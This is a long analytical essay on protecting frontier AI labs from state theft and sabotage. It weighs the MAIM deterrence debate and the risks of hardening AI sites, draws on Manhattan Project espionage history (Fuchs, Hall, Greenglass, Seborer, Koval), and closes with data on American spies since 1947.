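Suppose 100 outsiders and 10 insiders try to rob an unguarded site, and half of each group succeeds. Insiders commit 5 of the 55 thefts, or 9 percent. The owner then hires guards who stop 99 of the outsiders and none of the insiders. If the last outsider succeeds, insiders commit 5 of the 6 thefts, or 83 percent. The guards have prevented 49 thefts, but someone who looked only at the remaining 6 would conclude that the guards had missed the main route.

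The nuclear cases could have the same explanation. Nuclear sites have fences and armed guards, and if those defenses kept outsiders away, we would expect the recorded cases to involve mostly insiders. We would expect the same if outsiders had never been much of a threat. The insiders' share of thefts therefore can't show which explanation is right. We would need to compare similar sites with and without guards.

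This reply is weaker for AI companies than for nuclear sites, because an outsider has to go to the site to steal plutonium but can try to steal a file over the network first. If the network is easy to break into, a fence may prevent very few thefts because few spies would have tried to climb it. Once the company has closed the network route, a state has more reason to send someone to the building or plant a microphone there. Walls therefore become more valuable as other defenses improve, which would explain why RAND's physical measures are concentrated at the top of the scale.

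The critics' argument about money is strongest as advice on what to do first. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some of the most effective measures against insiders don't have to be costly. He recommended starting with a list of the company's proprietary data and the people who can access it. A company without such a list would be foolish to begin with shielded walls. But making the list would take little money away from a building, and the expensive choices come later, when a company tries to keep out a leading state.

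At that point, time may be more of a constraint than money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that companies can't quickly complete staff screening and monitoring, physical infrastructure, or supplier checks when circumstances change. They think a supply of cleared staff needs sustained investment well before a company depends on it. A company that relied on vetting instead of physical fortification would still have to start years ahead.

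## The case that theft protection serves as cover for hardening against attack

Even people who doubt the value of physical fortification accept that a company trying to keep out a leading state's spies would need isolated, shielded buildings. Foreign governments would notice the construction and have to judge whether the owner only wanted to keep spies out or was also preparing to keep operating under attack. A suspicious government could conclude that protection against spies was a pretext for building a project nobody could shut down.

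### Peace through vulnerability

This suspicion makes most sense under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use those weapons, and would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the system. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert interference and escalating to physical attacks if that failed.

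They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company going from about 200 researchers to 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the risk alone gives a developer reason to hold back. But it requires the project to be vulnerable to sabotage. They think today's projects are, because large data centers give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most labs have lax security, and the supply chains for the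 best chips are fragile.

### The advice on hardening and secrecy

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as "a drastic escalation", though they don't say which measures would qualify. If a rival hardens its projects anyway, they write, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider what they call sober next steps.

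They apply that claim only to a rival that has already dismissed demands for transparency and negotiation, and has kept going despite milder sabotage. A company that installs spare generators in peacetime does not meet those conditions.

Hendrycks also objects to very strong protection against theft. He told Frazier and colleagues that security able to keep out a superpower would take many years, make American companies less competitive and probably be destabilizing. He said companies might have to fire their Chinese staff, require clearances for everyone, or move the work to a desert or a SCIF. He preferred the model of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed inspection flights over their territory. Aschenbrenner's fortified national effort is close to what Hendrycks calls extremely escalatory. Hendrycks also thinks nobody could keep such an effort secret, since the data center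 would be visible to satellites and people would notice that hundreds of researchers were missing.

His objection allows weaker security. He wants superpowers to cooperate in keeping dangerous biological capabilities away from rogue actors, and a company could try to keep out criminals and terrorists but not China. That would be roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. But a company that deliberately stopped there would be exposed to every intelligence service able to run a level 4 operation, including those outside the deterrence regime.

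### How fear of spies could serve as cover

Suppose a government wants an AI project that its rivals can't stop. They may attack before the defenses are ready if it says so, but it can instead say it fears spies, which they can't refute. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves argue that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, so a rival's denial would carry little weight.

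Many of the measures needed to prevent theft are also needed to protect against attack. An isolated network makes it harder both to copy the weights and to corrupt a training run, and a guard can stop a saboteur as well as a thief. The government could therefore remove much of the sabotage threat before it built anything that only made sense as protection against attack.

A rival may be alarmed even if the government is telling the truth. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes for its own defense leave another less secure, whatever the first state intends. Good theft protection keeps a rival from catching up by stealing the model, and makes it harder for the rival to see how far the project has advanced or to interfere with it quietly.

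Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that stolen models could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter writing as one of the MAIM paper's team replied beneath their essay that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between states. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On that reasoning, even an effort meant only to stop theft could make war more likely.

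A site reveals less about its owner's intentions if the owner would probably have built it anyway. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that the United States is making a bid for dominance. They think it would build shielded, isolated labs with 90 percent probability if it is, and with 60 percent probability if it only fears spies. Seeing such a lab should raise their estimate from 20 to about 27 percent. If they instead see a data center buried under a mountain, which they would expect with 50 percent probability in a bid for dominance and 5 percent otherwise, their estimate should rise to about 71 percent.

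These invented numbers illustrate the limits of the pretext. Fear of spies is a believable reason to shield a lab but a poor reason to build a deep bunker. Even with their estimate of American intentions at 27 percent, though, the analysts might advise their government to act soon if they thought it was about to lose its last chance to interfere.

### Deceit and honest dual use

Nobody appears to have publicly accused an AI company or a government of using protection against espionage as cover for hardening against attack. The charge is inferred from deterrence theory and has no known case behind it. The closest real accusation concerns public relations. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups blamed China and its proxies for stirring up online opposition to American data centers. Critics replied that the industry was using China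 as a bogeyman to distract from genuine local opposition.

Theft protection is a deliberate pretext only if the planners want protection against attack and talk about spies because it sounds less threatening. If they do fear spies, and the site they build also resists sabotage, it is honest dual use. Both cases would look the same in a satellite photograph. Internal documents could show which one is true, and so might a budget that includes equipment for keeping the site running during an attack. Refusing inspections is weaker evidence of deceit, because an honest owner may also worry that the inspectors will steal something.

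Many advocates openly ask for protection against both theft and sabotage. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) warned that American AI research was vulnerable to both and called for military-grade safeguards. The Harrises and the SL5 draft discuss sabotage just as openly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for running finished models where outsiders could neither read the models nor tamper with them. People using theft as a cover story would probably say less about sabotage. A government that hasn't published its reasons could still have other motives.

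Advocates can openly cite sabotage because it is a good enough reason to harden a site. Hendrycks recommended that the United States prepare cyberattacks on foreign data centers and the power plants that supply them. A Chinese planner who heard this would have an obvious reason to build defenses, without needing a pretext. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises.

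This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it does little to reassure a rival. If MAIM is correct, a site that nobody can sabotage is dangerous even when its owner is open about why it was built.

### Letting in saboteurs but not thieves

A company that followed the advice to stay open to sabotage would find it hard to prevent theft, because an intruder with enough access to corrupt a training run may well be able to copy the code or the model too. Hendrycks seems to accept this exposure. He described American AI work as basically an open book and said a single unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack could expose nearly everything to China. He thinks such visibility can help keep the peace, while Aschenbrenner thinks it gives away the American lead.

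But some sabotage doesn't require breaking in. Hendrycks suggested that a state could disable the power plant serving a data center, and he wanted data centers away from cities so that such an attack wouldn't cut off residents' electricity. A company could therefore guard its weights against theft to the highest standard but leave its power supply exposed, so that a state could still stop the project.

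The arrangement would make sabotage cruder, because a rival shut out of the network would lose its most covert options and might have to begin with a visible attack. The rival would also know less about whether an attack was necessary.

Inspections could replace some of the lost information. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state would obtain inspections by threatening to respond when a rival crosses a red line, but may need the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without a precise line. They note that American generals have left unclear which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US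 power grid. But a lab can move toward automated research gradually, with no step as unmistakable as an attack on the grid.

### Whether vulnerability keeps the peace

Hardening can weaken deterrence only if the threat of sabotage deters anyone in the first place. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM can work as nuclear deterrence does. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but it isn't clear which advance in AI should trigger a response. Sabotage might also fail or provoke a war. They note that in its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They suggest that the United States could instead promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make it hard for rivals to know where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination over red lines.

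MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, malware built to destroy hardware, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. A state that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence may accept delays. But instead of hardening, MIRI recommends setting red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which other countries can monitor more easily. Hiding or dispersing data centers would also make monitoring harder.

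Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to continue, partly because it would have to divert resources from research to hardening. This weakens their claim about hostile intent. A cautious state might also harden if threatened with sabotage, so hardening alone is poor evidence of a bid for dominance. Most of the evidence has to come from the state's refusal to negotiate or allow inspections.

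Some critics think hardening would make war less likely. Michael Mazarr of RAND, with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They warned that relying on such threats could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later proposed, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, formal mutual promises not to attack AI progress, combined with hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict.

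Mazarr compares this with the Cold War, when each side's nuclear forces could survive a first strike and still retaliate. The comparison is imperfect because a missile silo protects the ability to retaliate, while a hardened data center also protects the ability to finish the project the rival fears. If that project could suddenly bring dominance, as Hendrycks believes, hardening it is more like building a missile defense that removes the other side's ability to retaliate. Mazarr expects AI power to grow gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can dominate. If he is right, a rival has much less reason to attack any particular site, or to panic when its owner protects it.

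He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own infrastructure. But if China did the same, both countries would lose some of the information that is supposed to keep them calm.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that any such regime would probably be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Leaders who don't think in MAIM's terms have less reason to see a shielded lab as preparation for dominance. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. He accepts that this could change if one side came to fear strategic defeat. A site built years earlier to keep out spies might then alarm Beijing, even if its owner had changed nothing.

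## How the bomb's secrets left the Manhattan Project's guarded sites

The dispute over AI laboratories has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which used fences, guards, vetting, surveillance and compartmentalization together. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Its design was virtually identical to the one the United States had tested four years earlier at Trinity in New Mexico, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. Soviet intelligence had received the design from people who worked at Los Alamos.

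### The wartime security system

Scientists designed and built the first bombs at Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico that History News Network describes as ringed by tall fences and armed guards. A photograph in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* shows another barbed-wire fence separating the technical buildings from the homes. Staff had photo badges. Censors regularly checked the mail from late 1943, and security officers listened to phone lines, according to *Why spy?* by Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy. Counterintelligence agents acted as bodyguards to Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, and accompanied him almost everywhere. But soldiers got weekend passes and longer leave, and scientists could drive to the nearest town.

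General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought compartmentalization was the heart of security. The Army split up factory blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one set, and told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Oppenheimer loosened the compartments inside Los Alamos. According to *Oscar Seborer*, by the laboratory's historian (Carr, 2020), technicians could see only what their tasks required, but scientific staff had broader access and could attend technical meetings that covered several divisions. The rules for exchanges with other sites remained much stricter. A 1943 agreement with the Chicago laboratory named the individuals who could share information. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only if Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

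Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had both been Communists. In June 1943 an Army investigator concluded that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party, but Groves ordered his clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project." Soviet intelligence pursued Oppenheimer for years, and as far as historians know, he rejected every approach. A strict ban on people with Communist ties would have removed the project's scientific leader without preventing any known theft by him.

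Military police and civilian guards protected Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants enriched uranium. Most workers didn't know exactly what their building produced, and officials gave staff at one plant a plausible but false explanation of its work. The laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago belonged to universities in busy urban areas, so their staff could meet outsiders without travelling far. Another group worked on a reactor project in Montreal, Canada.

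### The spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He had been an active member of the Communist Party in Germany before he fled to Britain. The British interned him for a time, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls, another German refugee, recruited him for Britain's atomic program. Fuchs offered to help Soviet intelligence in late 1941, about two years before Britain sent him to the United States with a delegation of scientists. The Americans accepted his British clearance, so his political past didn't keep him out.

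Fuchs started in New York, where he worked on the theory of the control system for a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. In February 1944 he met Harry Gold, an American chemist and courier for the Soviet civilian intelligence service later known as the KGB. The historian John Earl Haynes describes their recognition signal in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*. Fuchs had to hold a book and a tennis ball, while Gold wore gloves and carried a third glove. KGB officers complained that they couldn't think of a dumber arrangement, but nobody noticed the signal.

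Then the Americans moved Fuchs to Los Alamos, and the KGB lost track of him for months, until he visited his sister. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb and played a major part in developing implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core to set off a nuclear explosion. In 1945 he drove to Santa Fe in his own car, picked up Gold and went to the Castillo Street Bridge, where he handed Gold the bomb plans from his briefcase, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

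Guards might have found the plans if they had searched Fuchs's briefcase as he left Los Alamos, but he knew the design well enough to rewrite much of it from memory in Santa Fe. The more important failure was in vetting him before he arrived.

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and went on spying there. American codebreakers eventually identified him through Venona, a project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. Very few senior scientists had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos, as the source in the cables had, so the codebreakers were able to identify him fairly quickly from the decrypted text. He confessed in January 1950 after British investigators confronted him.

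Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. His professors had recommended him, and the project took him on although he was a young Communist. He became a junior physicist on the implosion bomb. While on leave that October, he went looking for Soviet intelligence officers, who were at first highly suspicious of him. Carr (2020), in *The Project Y Spies*, credits Hall with giving the Soviets their first information directly from Los Alamos. Hall's college roommate later traveled to New Mexico to collect more.

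Vetting missed Hall's politics, and surveillance missed his search for a Soviet contact. The Venona decrypts exposed him after the war. FBI agents questioned him in March 1951, but he admitted nothing, and the government dropped the case because it didn't want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables.

David Greenglass, a machinist, had joined the Young Communist League in 1943, but the Army sent him to Los Alamos anyway. There he made models of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a network of spies in American industry. Army counterintelligence already knew Rosenberg was a Communist, so he couldn't safely visit New Mexico. He and his wife, Ethel, recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without arousing suspicion. She persuaded him, and he completed the arrangement while on leave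 in New York in late 1944.

Ruth then rented an apartment in Albuquerque, and the Army gave Greenglass weekend passes to stay with her. Gold collected Greenglass's information there on the same trip he met Fuchs. Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could learn, but vetting had not kept him, a Communist, out of the laboratory, and nobody was watching the apartment.

Combining the two meetings destroyed the network five years later. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, who had kept a map of Santa Fe in his home. Gold told the FBI about the Army sergeant in Albuquerque, and agents soon traced the apartment to the Greenglasses. Greenglass confessed and named Rosenberg. Haynes thinks the Rosenberg case would never have happened if the KGB had compartmentalized its operation by sending a different courier to each spy.

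Oscar Seborer, the fourth spy, was an electrical engineering student whom the Army assigned to the project after he enlisted. He worked at Oak Ridge before arriving at Los Alamos in December 1944. There he helped develop the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously, and he later worked on measurements for the Trinity test. His family's extensive Communist connections again didn't keep him out.

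Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced together Seborer's story from FBI files. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg. In 1955 Needleman wrote in a note that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb," showed the note to a fellow Communist who was an FBI informant, and then burned it. But Seborer had left the United States in 1951 and was by then living in Moscow.

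A New York Times article in January 2020 claimed that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos and had played a crucial role in the Soviet bomb. Carr rejected this in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020). He thinks Seborer knew a lot about the firing circuit but had only a limited view of the rest. Seborer may have seen things outside his own work, since the laboratory let people leave safes open as long as someone with access was watching. In 1956 a Los Alamos official wrote that someone who knew even a little nuclear physics could have worked out the basic principle of implosion from material in Seborer's postwar division. Someone who knew only the principle would still have been far from having a working design.

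Nobody has found the documents Seborer passed, so both sides infer what he gave away from what he could have seen. Carr has better evidence that Seborer's access was limited than the Times had that he was important. Still, Seborer had some value to Moscow. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reports that a 1948 message from KGB headquarters listed his code name with those of Hall and Greenglass among sources it had lost at Los Alamos.

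### Spies at other sites

George Koval is the clearest failure of vetting. He was born in the United States, but his Communist parents moved the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, recruited him and sent him back to America under his real name. When the Army drafted him, he hid the degree and explained away the missing years. He did so well on the Army's technical exams that it trained him as an engineer. The Army then assigned him, by chance, to the Manhattan Project.

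Koval worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at a facility in Dayton, Ohio. Klehr and Haynes say his information mostly concerned plutonium production and polonium initiators, the small devices that release neutrons to start the bomb's chain reaction. He left the Army in 1946 and later returned to Moscow. The FBI learned only years later that he had been a spy. Haynes warns that historians know almost nothing about GRU operations, and the details of Koval's handovers remain obscure.

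Like Fuchs, Allan Nunn May came to North America in 1943 as part of the British scientific effort. He joined the reactor project in Canada, and the Americans relied on Britain's judgment of him too. Compartmentalization didn't keep him out of the Chicago laboratory, and he visited it several times in 1944 and met Groves. In February 1945 he told Soviet intelligence what he had learned. Investigators found out about him after Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that September.

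Some secrets were held outside the main fenced sites. Russell McNutt, an engineer whom Julius Rosenberg recruited, helped design major facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from a contractor's office in New York. The KGB wanted him to move to Tennessee, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Neither the Soviets nor anyone else has identified that person, so the list of known spies is probably incomplete.

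### Why nobody caught the couriers

Nearly every handover that historians have been able to locate took place outside a guarded site. Fuchs met Gold in New York and Santa Fe. Hall made contact while on leave. Greenglass was on leave when he agreed to spy, and he delivered information at his wife's apartment. The histories don't describe any courier getting through the fence to collect a secret, and none needed to, because the spies had permission to leave.

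American counterintelligence had more success where it was already watching the people a spy met. The best-known cases come from Berkeley and Chicago. Joseph Weinberg, a student of Oppenheimer's who worked on the project at Berkeley, went to a local Communist organizer and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had bugged the organizer's house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. In 1944 Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, had lunch with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat while FBI and Army agents were following them.

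The project dismissed Kamen, although the evidence against him was weak. Kamen said the conversation was about nuclear medicine, and Haynes concedes that this may have been true. The Army didn't wait for proof because it wanted to prevent leaks, not win a trial. Acting without proof made surveillance more effective, but it also made punishing an innocent person easier.

The case of Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked for the project in New York and then in Chicago, shows how late a successful detection can come. Former professors had told Army investigators that he was strongly pro-Soviet, but the project hired him anyway. In 1944 Army agents saw him meet a man they later identified as Arthur Adams, a GRU officer. The Army called Hiskey up from the reserves and sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. An investigator secretly opened his luggage on the way and found seven pages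 of notes about the bomb project.

By then Adams had already sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium in his first known delivery, and another 3,869 pages in a second. Klehr and Haynes think Hiskey was probably the main source, though someone else may have supplied part of the material.

At Los Alamos, the couriers made this kind of surveillance much harder. Agents could follow Soviet diplomats and weapons scientists, but Gold was neither. He could meet a scientist, go home and later meet a Soviet officer, so the scientist and the officer never had to meet each other. Ruth Greenglass was even less conspicuous, because it was normal for an Army wife to visit her husband.

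The site's isolation still caused the Soviets trouble. The KGB couldn't find Fuchs after his transfer, Rosenberg couldn't go to New Mexico himself, and Gold had to travel across the country. Haynes thinks the KGB sent Gold to both Fuchs and Greenglass because it had nobody else available. Using separate couriers would have been easier if the site had been in New York. The remote location may therefore have helped expose the network in 1950, long after the bomb plans had left the site.

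Army counterintelligence and the FBI also focused on the wrong country. They worried most about Germany, then Japan and Italy, and ranked the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, fourth. Better guards at Los Alamos wouldn't have corrected that mistake, but more attention to Soviet couriers might have, although searching through everyone with Communist friends would have produced a very long list of suspects.

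### Did narrower access mean less damage?

Fuchs and Greenglass spied at the same laboratory and used the same courier, so comparing them gives a rough test of compartmentalization. Fuchs understood the implosion system in detail and knew at least something about every major part of the laboratory. He also knew how the Oak Ridge plant would separate uranium. Greenglass knew the shapes of certain explosive charges and how workers cast them. Carr considers Greenglass's information not particularly useful, except that it confirmed what other spies had said.

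On this evidence, spies with narrower access did less damage. But Fuchs also knew far more physics than Greenglass, who might not have understood what mattered in the same meetings, let alone remembered it accurately. The cases of Hall and Seborer don't show whether access or training explains the difference, because among the four spies, those with broader access also had more scientific training. Hall was a junior scientist, and his reports were less detailed than Fuchs's but more valuable than Greenglass's. Seborer had a technician's access, and Carr rates his information about equal to Greenglass's.

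Stricter compartments probably couldn't have kept the central secret from Fuchs, because he helped create it. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) says he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb. The laboratory could have kept him out of some meetings on other subjects, but to protect his own work, it needed to vet its physicists better or give the work to someone else.

A foreign intelligence service can also combine reports from spies who each know only part of a project. With only one spy, the KGB had to worry that he was exaggerating or feeding it false information. At Los Alamos it could compare reports from a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist, none of whom knew about the other two. Greenglass's sketchy knowledge was more useful to Moscow because the KGB could check it against Fuchs's reports. Compartmentalization limits what each spy can reveal,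 but it offers less protection as the number of spies grows.

A spy with access to only a small part of the project can learn something important, too. Koval's work on initiators and plutonium production covered only part of the bomb, but a country trying to build one needs all the parts. The damage depends on whether the spy supplies something the other country lacks, and the defender often doesn't know what that is.

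Some of the project's scientists thought compartmentalization also hindered their work. Leo Szilard, a physicist, told Congress that it had delayed them in realizing that enough uranium-235 could be produced for a bomb. He thought the United States could otherwise have had the weapon 18 months earlier. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month partly because he felt the policy restricted scientists too much. Groves disagreed, arguing that compartmentalization kept people focused on their own jobs.

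Szilard's figure is as large as some estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviets. But it is an angry critic's guess about what might have happened otherwise, so it can't support a careful comparison of the policy's harms and benefits. James Franck, a physicist who also disliked the policy, conceded after the war that the Army had been right to be strict, though he thought secrecy had wasted talent and time.

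### What the security system achieved

The project's security system caught many leaks, most of which seem to have been accidental. The official wartime history records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) describes the 100 espionage cases as "confirmed," which overstates what investigators had established.

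Some of the leaks were trivial. Several ministers in the South alarmed security officers by mentioning uranium-235 in their sermons, but investigators traced the references to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Others could have been more serious. A secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would end soon after "the product" was finished, then left the letter on a bus. A contractor in New York forgot a classified file at a train station. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives both examples in *AHF*, a piece in the Los Alamos Daily Post, and says that the project caught 1,500 "small fry" while the big fish got away.

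That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1,500 were investigations of leaks, not captured offenders. Fixing careless habits can also keep an enemy from learning that a site exists or what it does. But the high number is weak evidence of how well the system stopped spies, because someone who forgets a file is much easier to catch than someone who quietly copies it and keeps to a normal routine.

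Officials overestimated their success at stopping espionage while it was going on. A page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, claims that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of project information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that officials accidentally withheld the page when they released the rest of the history in July 2014, then declassified it that September. The project's counterintelligence agents had posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers, but Wellerstein says the security forces didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos. For about five years after Hiroshima, the laboratory seemed to have had no security breaches.

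The project protected its secrets much better from the Axis. Historians haven't found any German or Japanese agent inside it. German physicists heard rumors that the Allies were working on a bomb, but didn't get its secrets. The fences don't deserve all the credit, because German intelligence was already failing far from Los Alamos. The FBI had turned a German radio operator into a double agent soon after he arrived, and nearly everything Germany's agents in America sent home went through him.

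The Soviets also knew about the project before it had guarded sites. British spies, probably including the government secretary John Cairncross, told them in September 1941 about Anglo-American discussions of a bomb. British and American scientists had protected their results by ceasing to publish on nuclear fission, but their silence revealed that the subject had become important. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed it and warned Stalin in April 1942.

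KGB officers then spent several years trying to recruit the leading scientists on a list from Moscow, who ignored them or turned them away. The KGB succeeded at Los Alamos only after Fuchs arrived with the British, Hall volunteered and the Army happened to send Greenglass there. This history somewhat supports the view that the project was hard to penetrate from outside, but it more strongly supports the view that a state can wait until someone with access becomes available.

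There appears to be no documented case of an intruder breaking into a project site and taking an atomic secret. The fences may have prevented such thefts, or the Soviets may have had no reason to attempt them. Outsiders could approach the university sites at Berkeley and Chicago more easily, yet the known spies there were also employees. If guards at Los Alamos had forced the Soviets to recruit employees instead of breaking in, we'd expect more break-ins at the universities. This comparison covers only a few sites, and successful burglars might have left no trace, but it suggests that the Soviets preferred recruitment.

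The guards also had to prevent sabotage. Investigators found no definite case of sabotage by an enemy agent during the war, though someone, probably a disgruntled employee, drove nails through electric cables at an Oak Ridge plant. On March 10, 1945, a Japanese balloon bomb that had drifted across the Pacific hit a power line away from Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Its bombs didn't explode, but the electrical surge triggered safety devices that shut down all three reactors, briefly stopping production. A stronger fence wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, but protected backup power might have.

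### How much time the Soviets saved

OSTI estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and February 1951, or later, without stolen secrets, instead of in August 1949. This is the only numerical estimate among the accounts here, and OSTI doesn't explain how its historians calculated it.

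Haynes thinks the stolen information helped the Soviets greatly, though he doesn't give a number. Soviet physicists already understood the theory but needed practical knowledge, such as which ways of separating uranium worked and which were too expensive. The Americans had paid to try several methods, including some that failed. With their results, Soviet engineers could avoid the failed methods and build the bomb at what Haynes calls a fraction of the American cost, time and manpower. The lower cost mattered especially because the war had left much of the Soviet Union in ruins.

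Wellerstein accepts that Fuchs and the other spies gave the Soviets a reasonably complete understanding of implosion, but doubts that anyone can say how much time it saved. Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Also, most of the work in making a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to figure out most of that on their own.

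The estimates differ partly because bomb design and plutonium production can go on at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Soviets needed 48 months to produce enough plutonium and 60 months to design a bomb without help. If stolen plans cut the design work to 45 months, the first bomb would be ready 12 months sooner. But if producing the plutonium took 60 months, the same plans would save no time, though they might still save money and reduce the chance that the first test failed. Historians who agree about what Fuchs passed can therefore disagree about how much it sped up the Soviet bomb.

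Repeating the work reduced the time the plans saved, but they were still useful. A scientist who knows that a design has worked can test it with more confidence and spend less time on alternatives. Yuli Khariton, one of the leading Soviet weapons scientists, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs. His praise is good evidence that the information helped, though not of how many months it saved. Fuchs's later information about the hydrogen bomb apparently didn't help, because the ideas he passed on were essentially unworkable.

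The 1949 Soviet test came earlier than American officials expected. That gap is poor evidence of how much time the spies saved, because part of it may exist only because officials underestimated Soviet scientists and industry.

For Groves and officials who thought like him, secrecy would succeed if it delayed the Soviet bomb and made it more expensive, even if it couldn't prevent it forever. Even a year's delay could matter. Haynes says Stalin gave three reasons for finally allowing North Korea to attack the South, which it did in June 1950: the Soviet bomb made an American nuclear response less likely, the Communists had won in China, and an American speech had left South Korea outside the area the United States had promised to defend. If OSTI's estimate is right, better protection at Los Alamos could have delayed the Soviet bomb past June 1950 and removed the first reason, but Stalin might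 still have thought the other two were enough.

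## State theft since 1945 through insiders and networks

Every identified source of the atomic bomb's secrets had permission to be near them. Since 1945, investigators have caught enough spies to compare many cases, and computer networks have let states steal secrets without recruiting anyone. Two collections of cases, one of Americans who spied and one of Chinese espionage in the United States, give a rough picture of how secrets got out. Both include only cases that became public.

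### Americans who spied

The Defense Department founded its Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after John Walker, a Navy radioman, was found to have spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the center's database to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offenses between 1947 and 2015. The table sorts them by when they started.

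| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| A foreign intelligence service recruited them | 39% | 20% | 24% |
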